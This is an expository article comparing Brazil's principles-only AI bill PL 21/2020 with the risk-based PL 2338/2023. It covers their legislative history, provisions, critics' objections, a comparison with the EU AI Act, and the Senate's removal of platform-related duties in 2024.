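# Brazil's move from a principles-only AI bill (PL 21/2020) to a risk-based one (PL 2338/2023)

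## The Chamber's 2021 bill and the case for principles only

Brazil's National Congress has been considering bills for a general law on artificial intelligence since 2019, but none had become law by August 2026. The first of the two most important bills, PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), is a short text of principles and guidelines with no penalties. The lower house passed it in 2021. The second, PL 2338/2023, sorts AI systems by risk, gives rights to the people they affect and sets duties for the riskier uses. The upper house passed it in 2024 in place of the first. The two bills reflect a disagreement about whether a legislature should write binding rules for AI early, or state principles first and wait to write rules until it knows where the problems are.

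A bill must pass both houses of Congress, the Chamber of Deputies and the Federal Senate. The house that votes second can approve, reject or amend it. If it amends the bill, the house where the bill began accepts or refuses the changes before the text goes to the president for signature or veto. The Chamber would therefore have had the final decision on any Senate changes to PL 21/2020, which began there, while the Senate has the final decision on any Chamber changes to PL 2338/2023, which a senator introduced.

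The Senate held PL 21/2020 for a little over three years. On 10 December 2024 it passed PL 2338/2023 instead (Brasil de Fato, 2024). It archived the older bill the same day, according to the official record of that bill's passage, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*. PL 2338/2023 then went to the Chamber, where a special committee, which the consultancy Brownpipe dates to 20 May 2025, held hearings. Data Privacy Brasil's *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) covers those hearings.

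| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 February 2020 | Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduces PL 21/2020 in the Chamber |
| 6 July 2021 | The Chamber approves an urgency procedure for the bill |
| 29 September 2021 | The Chamber passes Luísa Canziani's rewrite, 413 to 15 |
| 3 February 2022 | The Senate reads the bill and joins it to two AI bills of its own |
| 8 December 2022 | The Senate adds the final report of its jurists' commission to the file |
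| 2023 | Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduces PL 2338/2023 |
| 10 December 2024 | The Senate passes PL 2338/2023 and archives PL 21/2020 |
| March 2025 | PL 2338/2023 reaches the Chamber |
| 20 May 2025 | The Chamber sets up a special committee on the bill |
| August 2026 | The bill still awaits the report of the committee's rapporteur |

### From Bismarck's draft to the vote

Bismarck, a deputy from the state of Ceará, wrote a draft that already consisted mostly of principles. It contained one working instrument, the AI impact report, which would describe a system's life cycle and the measures for managing its risks at each stage. Data Privacy Brasil, a school and research association for data protection and digital rights, noted in its comments on the draft that Article 13 let federal, state and municipal authorities ask for these reports to be published.

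On 6 July 2021 the Chamber placed the bill under urgency, which lets the full house vote before its committees finish. Two days later the Science and Technology Committee held a public hearing. One speaker, Paulo Curado, headed a network of AI research centres with links to the science ministry. In *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 021/2020 Inteligência Artificial*, he listed nine sets of AI principles already in circulation, from the OECD's to Beijing's. He described regulation as still under full discussion and named the maturity of bias-reduction techniques as one of its challenges. Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, also spoke at a hearing of the committee. Business groups thought the preparation adequate. The *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), signed by the software industry association ABES and fourteen other bodies,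 credited Canziani and both houses with maturing the debate through public hearings.

They had much less time with the final text. Canziani, who would later chair the 2025 special committee, was the bill's rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and usually writes the version that goes to the vote. ABES dates her substitute text, a full rewrite, to 28 September 2021. The Chamber voted the next day. She delivered her opinion from the floor that day, according to the sitting summary in Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021).

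The Workers' Party (PT) wanted to postpone the vote, and its deputy Leo de Brito argued that the text needed adjusting. He then withdrew the party's delaying motions, and the PT voted in favour. Only the left-wing PSOL opposed the bill. Its deputy Talíria Petrone thought there had been too little discussion and too few hearings, the news site Congresso em Foco reported. *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021), a briefing by the law firm TozziniFreire, gives the vote as 413 to 15.

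Two PT amendments then failed. One would have required an impact study, with a public report, before high-risk AI projects were developed. It would have restored, in a stronger form, the impact report that Canziani's version had dropped from the earlier drafts. Accounts of the other amendment differ. Congresso em Foco describes a scheme for involving users in preventing discrimination by AI programs, while TozziniFreire describes a requirement for diversity measures in public administration. The bill's margin is a poor measure of how many deputies preferred a principles-only law, because the PT voted for the text and, in the same sitting, for an obligation that the text lacked.

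### What the ten articles provided

The Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* is the English version of the bill that went to the Senate. Article 2 defines an AI system as one that starts from objectives that humans set and can, by processing data, learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, making predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. It then lists techniques: machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, statistical methods, and search and optimisation. The bill excludes automation that only follows preset parameters. The list does not fit the definition well, because many logic-based systems apply rules that programmers wrote and do not learn.

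Articles 3 and 4 set out the bill's aims and foundations, which include free enterprise, free competition and the "freedom of business models" as well as human rights, non-discrimination and data protection. Bismarck's draft had named respect for labour rights as a foundation and the reduction of social and regional inequality as an aim. The text the Chamber passed omits both but adds protection of the environment.

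Article 4 also encourages self-regulation through codes of conduct and guides to good practice, which "may serve as indicative elements of compliance". If someone challenged a company's conduct and the company had followed its industry's code, it could cite this as evidence of compliance, but not as conclusive evidence. The bill sets no procedure for approving a code, although Article 8 has sector regulators recognise self-regulatory institutions.

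The eight principles of Article 5 vary a good deal in strength. Non-discrimination only means mitigating the possibility of discriminatory use, and the search for neutrality is expressly a recommendation. Security measures must be compatible with best practice and international standards, but the bill limits this to means that are reasonable, available at the time and economically viable. Transparency comes closest to an individual right. People are to know when they are dealing directly with an AI system such as a chatbot, who operates it and, where there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights, the general criteria by which it works. Trade and industrial secrets limit these disclosure requirements, and another law can override them. The last principle, "data availability", is in effect a copyright exception that allows training on protected works so long as the owner's normal exploitation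 of the work is unaffected.

Article 6, the centre of the bill, limits how the state may regulate AI. Authorities may write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. The body already responsible for each sector must handle its rules, and must first hold a public consultation and analyse the regulatory impact. Any intervention must be proportionate to each system's concrete risks and their probability. Authorities must always compare those risks with the system's benefits and with the risks of similar systems that do not use AI. For example, an authority considering a rule for diagnostic software would have to consider how often doctors err without the software.

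The Chamber's bill already referred to risk but attached few consequences to it. In low-risk cases, the government should encourage innovation with flexible techniques. In high-risk cases, it *may* request information about a system's safety measures, within the limits of trade secrecy. The bill neither lists high-risk uses nor provides a test for identifying them. Under Article 5, companies must also disclose a system's general criteria when it poses a relevant risk to fundamental rights, and they must answer if an authority asks about safety. The bill does not prohibit any class of uses, set fines or create a regulator.

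Under Article 8, sector bodies are to monitor how risks are handled and "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities", following regulations from the federal executive. The bill thus postponed binding rules more than it rejected them, but it made them hard to adopt and, through Article 9, reserved the subject to the federal level.

The Portuguese text from the Câmara dos Deputados says that liability rules should follow *responsabilidade subjetiva* unless another law provides otherwise. Under this standard, an injured person recovers only by proving that the defendant was at fault, through intent or carelessness. Article 6 makes an exception for consumers, who need not prove fault, and keeps public bodies and private providers of public services liable for damage their agents cause. For example, a bank customer refused a loan by an automated system would not have to prove fault, but a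 job applicant rejected by a screening program would, unless another law helped her, because she has no consumer relation with the employer.

### Why its supporters wanted so little

ABES and its co-signatories made the fullest case for a principles-only bill. The signatories included credit bureaus, retailers' federations and associations of digital platforms. Binding rules would have applied to many of their members, but that interest alone does not determine whether they were right.

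Their main argument was that the debate over AI's dangers, though worthwhile, still lacked an understanding of the actual risks, and that neither the United States nor Europe had agreed on how to proceed. They wrote that a first law should therefore set principles and leave room for later regulations or statutes, once companies, academics and public bodies had observed concrete uses in each sector. The Rio Times reported Canziani as saying that the technology is dynamic and constantly evolving. A detailed statute would write one year's view of it into law, and Congress would have to pass another statute to correct any mistake.

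Supporters also pointed to AI's wide range of uses. Brazil already had a general data protection law, and ABES warned against treating AI as an extension of it. Oil prospecting and farming also use AI, often without using personal data. Rules designed around privacy or bias would fit such uses badly, so the manifesto praised the substitute for promoting good practice without prior prohibitions and leaving technical questions to sector regulators.

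The signatories relied on existing Brazilian law for enforcement. The constitution and current statutes would protect rights in AI cases, and the bill lists the data protection law, the consumer code, the competition law, the 2014 internet law and the access-to-information law as laws it must harmonise with. Given that protection and a shortage of public money, ABES saw no need for a new authority or AI-specific sanctions.

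Finally, Canziani told the house that failing to approve the bill that day would inhibit investment. She also presented the text as a selection of the best foreign experience, with risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. The bill adopted only part of the European approach, because the regulation that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 also banned some uses and placed binding duties on high-risk ones. The concern for a young industry had some basis. According to Curado's slides, AI projects with companies under Embrapii, a publicly funded innovation body, were worth R$213.2 million as of February 2021, with Embrapii paying a third. In November 2021 Congress's entrepreneurship caucus wrote to the Senate asking it to approve the bill.

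ABES also promised predictability, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Although companies would have known that the bill itself created no special licence or new fine, they would have known much less about what "beneficial purpose" or "human centrality" required of a given product. Article 8 also left future duties to several regulators.

### The objections of 2021 and 2022

Critics first objected to the bill's lack of enforcement. FGV (2022), a technical note from the research foundation Fundação Getulio Vargas, discussed the absence of penalties for non-compliance under a separate heading and described Articles 3 to 6 as an ethical frame. Data Privacy Brasil argued that a law made almost entirely of principles, without inspection or coercion, gives up what distinguishes a law from a voluntary code. It was criticizing Bismarck's draft, but the objection applies at least as well to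 Canziani's version, which dropped the impact report. The association accepted that strict command-and-control regulation had often failed and that principles can guide conduct while institutions mature, but it wanted to combine principles with some firm duties.

Supporters replied that existing law already provided enforcement. That is a good answer where an older statute covers the harm and someone enforces it. The data protection law, for instance, lets people request review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, and it provides for fines. The reply is weaker for new duties in the AI bill. If a company hid from its customers that they were writing to a chatbot, the bill provided no penalty, and a customer would have had to complain under another law.

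Like ABES, Data Privacy Brasil started from uncertainty, but it drew the opposite conclusion. It invoked the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, this meant assessing a system before its use, adding safeguards as the threat to fundamental rights grew and, in grave cases, not using the system at all. The association asked that the law itself set the minimum content of impact reports, and that the reports be open to the public and prepared with the people affected. It said Brazil's data protection law had caused legal uncertainty by creating an impact report without spelling out the procedure. This turns one of the supporters' arguments against them, since a vague duty can be harder for a company to plan for than a precise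 one.

ABES would answer that nobody can write a sensible procedure for risks that nobody yet understands, and that sector regulators would do it better later. Much of the case for waiting depends on how reversible the harms are. Waiting does little harm if the worst result is a bad crop forecast, but a great deal if a police force uses faulty face recognition in the meantime. This is a difficulty for the principles-only position because the bill required no impact assessment before a system came into use. Sector bodies were to evaluate risks and mitigation measures in concrete cases, and could request information where they found a high risk, but the bill did not require their evaluation before a system was launched.

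The bill's treatment of transparency also drew criticism. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022), a submission to the Senate's jurists from the Institute for Research on Internet and Society (IRIS), addressed both transparency and explainability. Data Privacy Brasil focused on the state, which has more power than citizens and a constitutional duty to make its acts public. It argued that business secrecy should not block audits of systems that public bodies adopt. The passed text protects commercial and industrial secrets even when an authority asks about a high-risk system. Supporters could point to the rights to information in Article 5 and argue that sector regulators could set stricter rules, but those regulators would have worked under the same secrecy clause.

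The liability rule requires proof that may be hard to get. With some machine-learning systems, as Data Privacy Brasil explained in another context, one can know the inputs and outputs without knowing how the system got from one to the other. A person who must show that a developer was careless may therefore have no way to find out, while the developer holds the records. The rule's defenders could fairly point to its exceptions. ABES stressed that the substitute kept existing law for consumers and for dealings with the state, which covers a large share of ordinary encounters with AI, and that elsewhere it tied each company's responsibility to its own part in the chain. So a small firm that supplies one component would not pay for another firm's misuse of it.

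That leaves the job applicant, and perhaps some consumers. The exception for consumers makes each company liable only "within the limit of their effective participation" in the harm. Brazil's consumer code, however, generally makes those who cause an injury jointly liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them. The same paragraph says that the code still applies, so a court would have had to decide which rule prevailed. The Senate's jurists included a panel on civil liability regimes in their hearing of 13 May 2022 (Senado Federal, 2022).

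## The Senate's jurists' commission and the case for rights and graded risk

On 17 February 2022, two weeks after the Senate had read PL 21/2020, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created a commission of jurists to draft a substitute text for it and for two senators' bills on the same subject. He did not put the Chamber's text to a vote. Pacheco wanted to raise the level of public debate, according to *Parecer* (2024) by Eduardo Gomes, the senator who reported on the AI bills.

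Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Other members included Danilo Doneda, who had helped write Brazil's data protection law, the consumer-law scholar Claudia Lima Marques, and Bruno Bioni, whose association had asked for firm duties in the Chamber's bill. Their backgrounds may help explain why the commission's draft gives individuals claims against companies, much as data protection and consumer law do.

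The commission heard 54 speakers in twelve hearings over four days in April and May 2022. It also received 103 written submissions from companies, public bodies, academics and civil society. An international seminar in June had another 24 speakers. Five working groups drafted the chapters, and the final report was more than 900 pages long.

Mendes gave the commission's reasons at its last meeting (Senado Federal, *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). She called the Chamber's bill pioneering and said the jurists had tried to go further, for the sake of both economic development and constitutional rights. She said Brazil's deep inequality and structural racism had been a constant concern, which was why the draft tried to reduce the risks of AI systems. She also expected this to give companies more legal certainty. The members approved the report unanimously.

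The jurists drew on foreign models. Mendes said that every AI regulation then in preparation graded systems by risk, and the jurists' risk classes resemble those in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The jurists changed some terms, including "user", which foreign documents applied to a company that uses an AI system. They chose "operator" instead because Brazilians would take "user" to mean the consumer.

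The jurists had been asked to prepare a substitute for existing bills, but Pacheco introduced their draft as a new one, PL 2338/2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Bill No. 2338 of 2023 regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence* dates this to 3 May 2023. An article on the site RedeGN objects that the jurists' final report never justified starting from scratch, and mentions rivalry between the houses and hostility to big technology companies as possible explanations. Introducing a new bill moved the final decision on the text from the Chamber to the Senate.

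### ChatGPT and the timing

The commission approved its report on 1 December 2022, one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its hearings had ended in May and its seminar in June. Generative AI therefore did not push Brazil from principles to binding rules. The jurists defined AI by its predictions, recommendations and decisions, without mentioning text or images, and worried about older uses such as credit scoring, hiring and criminal investigation. None of the nine chapters in the bill Pacheco filed is about generative models.

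Generative AI later changed the bill. The text the Senate passed adds "content" to the outputs that define an AI system and has a section on general-purpose and generative models. ChatGPT may also have made the subject more urgent to senators after 2022, but it was released too late to explain their commission's choice of regulatory model.

### How the text that passed works

The fullest version of the text is the substitute that Gomes presented in *Complementação de Voto* on 3 December 2024. The Senate passed it a week later. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that in between, Article 44, on a public database of high-risk systems, was reworded and one more amendment was accepted. That amendment, Senator Marcos Rogério's *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, leaves rules on online content to a separate law.

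The text defines AI broadly. *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's infographic (Campos Thomaz, 2025), describes the definition as covering virtually any software. The text exempts private non-commercial use, systems solely for national defence, and research before release. It places duties on developers, distributors and deployers, who use a system in their own name or for their own benefit.

The first step is a preliminary assessment, in which a company works out its system's level of risk. Article 12 makes this optional for most systems. Doing it counts in the company's favour if an authority later considers a penalty, and an authority can demand it or reclassify the system. CGI.br, Brazil's multi-stakeholder internet governance committee, finds this contradictory because the later duties depend on a level of risk that nobody has to establish. It wants "may" changed to "must". The duties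 for a high-risk system apply whether or not the company assessed it, but a company that skips the assessment is more likely to miss them, and an authority may learn of the system only after a complaint.

Article 13 prohibits systems of *excessive risk*. These are:

- systems meant to induce behaviour that harms health, safety or other fundamental rights, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities to the same effect;
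- systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will offend or reoffend;
- systems for producing or spreading child sexual abuse material;
- universal social scoring by public authorities, where it is illegitimate or disproportionate;
- autonomous weapons;
- real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in places open to the public.

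The last ban has four exceptions. Police may use live identification in a criminal investigation with a judge's prior authorisation, and to find victims, missing people or anyone under grave and imminent threat. They may also use it to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or carry out arrest warrants. Any large city has outstanding warrants, so the last exception could allow almost constant use. The main limit is that use must be proportionate and strictly necessary.

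Two of the other bans fit badly with the rest of the text. The bill excludes systems solely for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons would mostly affect other users, such as the police. Article 13 appears to forbid some official investigations that predict offences by profiling individuals, but Article 14 treats them as high-risk, and therefore legal.

The *high-risk* class in Article 14 has twelve entries:

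- safety devices in critical infrastructure;
- selecting and assessing students;
- hiring and managing workers;
- deciding access to essential services and benefits;
- ranking emergency calls;
- helping judges investigate facts and apply the law;
- autonomous vehicles in public spaces;
- medical diagnosis and procedures;
- police searches of large datasets for behavioural patterns;
- official investigations that weigh evidence or predict offences;
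- biometric emotion recognition;
- immigration and border control.

Some entries apply only where the risk to people is significant. A system is outside the class if it does not influence the outcome or if it performs a narrow procedural task. Regulators can add uses after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis, using criteria such as how reversible the harm is. CIPL (2024), a policy centre commenting on an earlier draft, had asked for a presumption that companies could rebut. The passed text partly meets this request by letting a company petition the sector regulator with its own assessment.

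Everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, has the right to know that they are interacting with one, to data protection and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. People affected by high-risk systems also have the right to an explanation, to contest the result and to human review of decisions. Explanations must be free and in plain language, but trade secrets limit their content. A company can forgo human supervision of a system if it proves that supervision would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and if it adopts effective alternatives.

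Developers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep documentation, test for reliability or safety, and take measures against discriminatory bias. They must also produce an algorithmic impact assessment before the system goes on the market and update it throughout the system's life. The assessment records risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The developer shares it with the sector regulator, and its conclusions are public except for trade secrets.

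The preliminary assessment is compulsory for general-purpose and generative models. If it shows systemic risk, meaning potential harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights, then before commercial release the developer must document its tests and the risks it could not remove, use only lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data and work to reduce energy use. These duties apply even if the model has an open-source licence. Developers of any generative system must also take steps against foreseeable risks to rights, the environment and the reliability of information, and synthetic content must carry an identifier of its origin.

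The passed text mostly leaves liability to existing law. The consumer code applies to consumers, and the civil code and special statutes apply to everyone else. The text omits the strict liability that the jurists had proposed for high-risk systems, but it requires judges to shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the victim is in a much weaker position or when the way the system works makes proof excessively hard. This addresses the worst problem with the 2021 bill's fault rule.

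Penalties start with a warning. An authority can fine a company up to R$50 million per violation or up to 2% of its group's gross revenue in Brazil, publicise the violation, and bar the company from regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) for up to five years. It can also suspend the AI system or prohibit the use of particular databases. Violations involving a prohibited system carry at least a fine and, for a company, suspension of its activities. The bans and the duties for general-purpose and generative models would take effect 180 days after publication, and most other duties after 730 days.

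### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a retailer buys software that scores CVs, and its recruiters read only the top fifth. Under PL 21/2020, the retailer would have had no duty to test the software before using it and would have faced no fine. A rejected applicant could at most have asked for the general criteria, and would have had to prove fault to win damages.

PL 2338/2023 lists the screening and filtering of job candidates as high-risk. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks might cover a program that converts CVs to one format, but not one that selects which ones a recruiter reads. The retailer, as deployer, must tell applicants that it uses AI and how to exercise their rights. It must also keep records of human supervision, check the results for discrimination, for instance by comparing the rates at which black and white applicants reach the top fifth, and act on any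 bias it finds. The software's developer must give the retailer the information it needs to do this. Someone, normally the developer, must also have completed an impact assessment before the software went on the market. Regulators would have to settle how much of that work falls to the retailer.

The applicant can demand an explanation, contest her score and ask for a person to review the decision. She has no right to the job or to the source code. The data protection law alone gives her less, because its right to review covers only fully automated decisions, and a retailer might avoid it by having a recruiter approve the software's list. The new rights to an explanation and to contest the result also cover recommendations and predictions, so she would keep them even if a recruiter approved the list.

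If the retailer ignores all this, the regulator can fine it or order it to stop using the software, and the applicant can sue, alone or in a collective action. The maximum fine is uncertain because the penalty clause sets two limits, 2% of revenue and R$50 million, without making clear how they combine. The data protection law uses the same figures, but it clearly limits the fine to 2% of revenue and caps that amount at R$50 million. Under that rule, a retailer with R$100 million in annual revenue could be fined up to R$2 million. If the AI bill's limits are separate alternatives, the same retailer could be fined up to R$50 million.

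### The case for this approach

Discrimination by software is hard for its victims to see, because a rejected job applicant knows only her own result, while the company holds the data that would show a pattern across thousands of applicants. Software trained on past hiring decisions in a country where employers have favoured white candidates can repeat that preference without anyone intending it. A principle of non-discrimination does little on its own, because the people who would invoke it lack the evidence. A duty to test makes the company, which has the data, do the work. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), from a coalition of digital rights groups, made a similar argument for active responsibility from the design stage, warning that AI would otherwise perpetuate and worsen structural discrimination.

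Supporters of the 2021 bill had worried about burdens on harmless uses such as farming and oil prospecting. Grading by risk addresses much of this concern. Filipe Medon, one of the jurists, said they had sought to regulate AI's interactions with people and not the technology itself. CGI.br points out that a system that is not high-risk, general-purpose or generative has only a few simple duties, which largely repeat other laws. A crop-forecasting program would therefore face few new obligations.

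The bill's written justification goes further, denying any trade-off between protecting rights and creating new economic value, as quoted by ANPD, the data protection authority. That is too strong, because testing and documentation cost money and small companies have less of it. Gomes acknowledged in his report that Brazil's federal audit court had warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. The passed text responds by requiring regulators to set lighter rules for small firms and startups. But it also leaves them to decide the deadlines for explanations, the method of impact assessments and the threshold for reporting serious incidents. On the day of publication, the retailer would know that its software was high-risk, but not how much work compliance would take.

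### How far the bill copies Europe

The charge that the bill copies European law has a basis. *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Privacy Security Academy memo on the bill as filed, called it "largely inspired by European legislation". The bill and the European law both ban some uses and put extra duties on a list of others. The lists overlap heavily, though the details differ more.

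| Point | PL 2338/2023 as passed by the Senate | EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights against high-risk systems | Explanation, contest and human review | Explanation of certain decisions; complaint to an authority |
| Classifying one's own system | Optional for most systems | Written reasons required to treat a listed use as not high-risk |
| Impact assessment on rights | All high-risk systems | Mainly public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance |
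| Conformity assessment before sale | Not a general requirement | Compulsory for high-risk systems |
| Social scoring | Ban covers public authorities | Ban covers public and private bodies |
| Emotion recognition at work | High-risk | Ban, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban | Military systems outside the Act |
| Civil liability | Own chapter | No rules |
| Highest fine | R$50 million or 2% of revenue in Brazil | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

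The European law treats a high-risk system much like a lift or a medical device, whose maker must show that it meets requirements before selling it. The Brazilian text gives more weight to the rights of the people affected. In Europe, a private employer that uses software to screen job applicants does not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, although the supplier must complete a conformity assessment. In Brazil, the same software would need an assessment of its impact on rights but not a conformity assessment.

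The Brazilian bill is more permissive than the EU Act on live face recognition. European police may use it to look for suspects only in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, while the Brazilian bill allows it for any arrest warrant. For the most powerful models, the EU presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, whereas the Brazilian bill sets no numerical threshold and bases the classification on their possible effect on rights. Unlike the EU Act, the Brazilian bill also requires payment for copyrighted works used in training.

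These differences make it hard to argue that Brazil would simply import Europe's costs. R$50 million was worth about €8 million when the Senate voted, and the Brazilian text requires less of companies before a sale. The objection is stronger against the risk categories themselves. Brazil took Europe's division into prohibited and high-risk uses, and most of the European list, before anyone had enforced the high-risk rules, so it had no evidence that the categories would identify the systems that do the most harm.

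## How the bill was cut to pass the Senate, and who pressed for the cuts

In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine Pacheco's bill together with PL 21/2020 and several other AI bills. Senator Carlos Viana chaired the committee, and Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur. Gomes belonged to the Liberal Party, the main opposition party, as did several of the senators who most wanted the bill cut. He also needed the support of government senators, who wanted to keep the bill strong.

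Gomes presented a preliminary text on 24 April 2024 and reports on 7 and 18 June. After three more hearings, which Senator Marcos Pontes had requested, he presented a revision on 4 July. Viana had planned a vote for 9 July but called it off that morning, saying that the committee would first clear up the disputed points one by one. He then spent more than four months on leave, and the next revision came in late November. Gomes told the committee that by 28 November he had analysed 149 amendments and received more than 2,000 pages of submissions (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024, the committee's verbatim transcripts).

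The committee planned its next vote for 3 December, and Gomes filed another revision that day. The meeting's agenda, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), shows that the committee added the revision at 12:40 and had postponed the meeting by 16:02. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação* reported that opposition and government senators had questioned two points and that Gomes gave both sides 48 hours to respond. On 5 December he read out his last changes and the committee approved the bill. The full Senate agreed to treat it as urgent the same day, but senators wanted more time to study the text (Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana*, 2024). They passed it on 10 December.

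The committee's vote was symbolic, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024). In such a vote, the chair asks those who agree to stay as they are, and nobody records individual positions. Descriptions of the full Senate's approval as unanimous need the same caution, because a symbolic vote shows that nobody forced a count, which is weaker evidence of unanimity than 81 recorded votes in favour.

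Gomes's successive reports also recommended declaring PL 21/2020 moot because the new bill had overtaken it. The Senate could therefore archive the Chamber's bill without voting on whether a principles-only law was a good idea.

### What happened to the platform provisions

The most disputed provisions concerned online platforms. Gomes's June report classed as high-risk the systems that online providers use to produce, select, recommend and distribute content on a large scale and with significant automation. A social network's feed is one example. On 4 July Gomes limited the entry to systems that could pose relevant risks to the law's foundations. This made the entry narrower but vaguer, because the foundations were broad values. The 3 December text listed twenty, ranging from freedom of expression to Brazil's competitiveness in international markets.

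The entry was still in the text of 28 November. Senators Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas then filed amendments to delete it, and Gomes did so on 3 December. He called the entry excessively generic and wrote that nobody should ever be able to use the bill against freedom of expression.

A second group of provisions referred to *information integrity*, which the bill defined as the result of an information ecosystem that makes reliable, diverse and accurate information available in time to promote freedom of expression. In late November Gomes rewrote the definition to make clear that it did not permit censorship. On 3 December he defended the term, noting that the United Nations, UNESCO and G20 leaders had used it, but on 5 December he dropped two of the provisions that relied on it.

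| Provision | 28 November | 3 December | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation and distribution is high-risk | Yes | No | No |
| Regulators may add high-risk uses because of risks to information integrity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developers of generative AI must reduce risks to rights, the environment and information integrity (Article 31) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Companies must report grave violations of information integrity as serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
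| The bill defines information integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only a separate law may regulate online content (Article 77) | No | No | Yes |

Article 77 may matter more than the deletion of recommendation systems from the high-risk list. Without it, regulators could have reversed the deletion, because they can add uses to the list. These include uses that threaten mental health or the development of children, and some people think social media feeds do both. But Article 77, which Rogério proposed, reserves for separate legislation any rules on the circulation of online content that could affect freedom of expression, expressly including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. A regulator that tried to bring feeds back under the bill would probably face a challenge based on that article.

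Article 31 of the 3 December text would have required anyone who sold a generative AI system, not only platforms, to take measures against foreseeable risks before release. The committee approved the bill without that article. A generative model still needs a preliminary assessment, and its output must still carry an identifier of origin. The stricter duties before release now apply only if the model poses systemic risk, and the high-risk duties apply only if someone puts it to a high-risk use.

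Oddly, the cut also removed a safeguard for freedom of expression that Gomes had added in late November to reassure critics. Regulators can no longer cite risks to free expression as a ground for adding a use to the high-risk list, for example a system that suppresses lawful political speech.

### Whether the bill threatened online speech

Opposition senators feared that an AI law would end up regulating online speech. A separate bill on online disinformation, known as the fake news bill, had stalled in the Chamber. Gomes assured senators on 4 July that they were not voting on that bill (*Notas Taquigráficas* of 4 July 2024). Senator Esperidião Amin replied that this calmed his fears but he would wait to see the text.

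Rogério was not reassured. He told the committee on 9 July that he had gone through the bill clause by clause and found that only a small part concerned AI, while much of the rest dealt with online networks and disinformation. He wanted Brazil to follow free, democratic countries (*Notas Taquigráficas* of 9 July 2024). Lucas suggested, without giving evidence, that the Supreme Court and the electoral court might want the bill passed quickly for reasons unrelated to AI.

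Viana thought that some critics were exploiting public ignorance to attract followers and money on social media. But he also said that if 1% or 2% of the text raised doubts, the committee should remove it to save the other 98%. The December deal took the same approach, although by then the doubtful part included a duty on all generative AI.

A high-risk classification would have required the platform to test its system, document it and assess its impact on rights. The bill did not order anyone to remove a post. The opposition's fear is more plausible as a claim about indirect pressure. Regulators would have had to decide what counted as a risk to information integrity, and a platform facing large fines might have suppressed lawful posts to be safe. The definition gave regulators little guidance, since people disagree about which information is reliable.

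Government senators answered that the dispute was partly artificial. Humberto Costa, of the PT, said that information integrity concerned the companies that make AI systems, not the people who spread false news. He argued that someone who asks such a system for an article, and perhaps pays for it, should be able to rely on what it produces (*Notas Taquigráficas* of 5 December 2024). This is a good defence of Article 31, which applied to developers, but a weaker one of the entry on content recommendation, which would have covered social networks directly.

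The case for that entry rested on scale. A feed makes millions of small choices about what people see, and no single choice may do enough harm to justify a complaint. An impact assessment could find harm that individual complaints would miss. Other high-risk duties fit feeds less well, since a user could hardly ask for human review of every post ranked too low. Gomes deleted the entry on 3 December, but wrote in the same document that the algorithms that mediate public debate should not filter information improperly.

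Rogério Carvalho, another PT senator, proposed a narrower rule. It would have classed as high-risk the large-scale distribution and prioritisation of content by services that children use or are likely to use, or that affect their fundamental rights. Gomes rejected the amendment because Article 13 already protected minors. But that protection mainly bans systems for producing or spreading child sexual abuse material. It would not require a video app's operator to study whether its recommendations keep thirteen-year-olds awake or show them content about self-harm.

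### Other duties that Gomes dropped or softened

Many other cuts had nothing to do with speech. Gomes's reports name the senators whose amendments he accepted, in whole or in part, so readers can match several changes to the senators' requests.

| Change | Senators who asked | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing how much debt a person can carry is no longer high-risk | Viana | June, completed on 4 July |
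| High-risk status depends on the likelihood and severity of harm | Lucas, Carlos Portinho, Vanderlan Cardoso | 4 July |
| Companies need not appoint a person in charge of AI governance | Pontes, Rogério, Laércio Oliveira | Late November |
| Research and testing before release fall outside the law, except tests in real conditions | Rogério, Oliveira | Late November |
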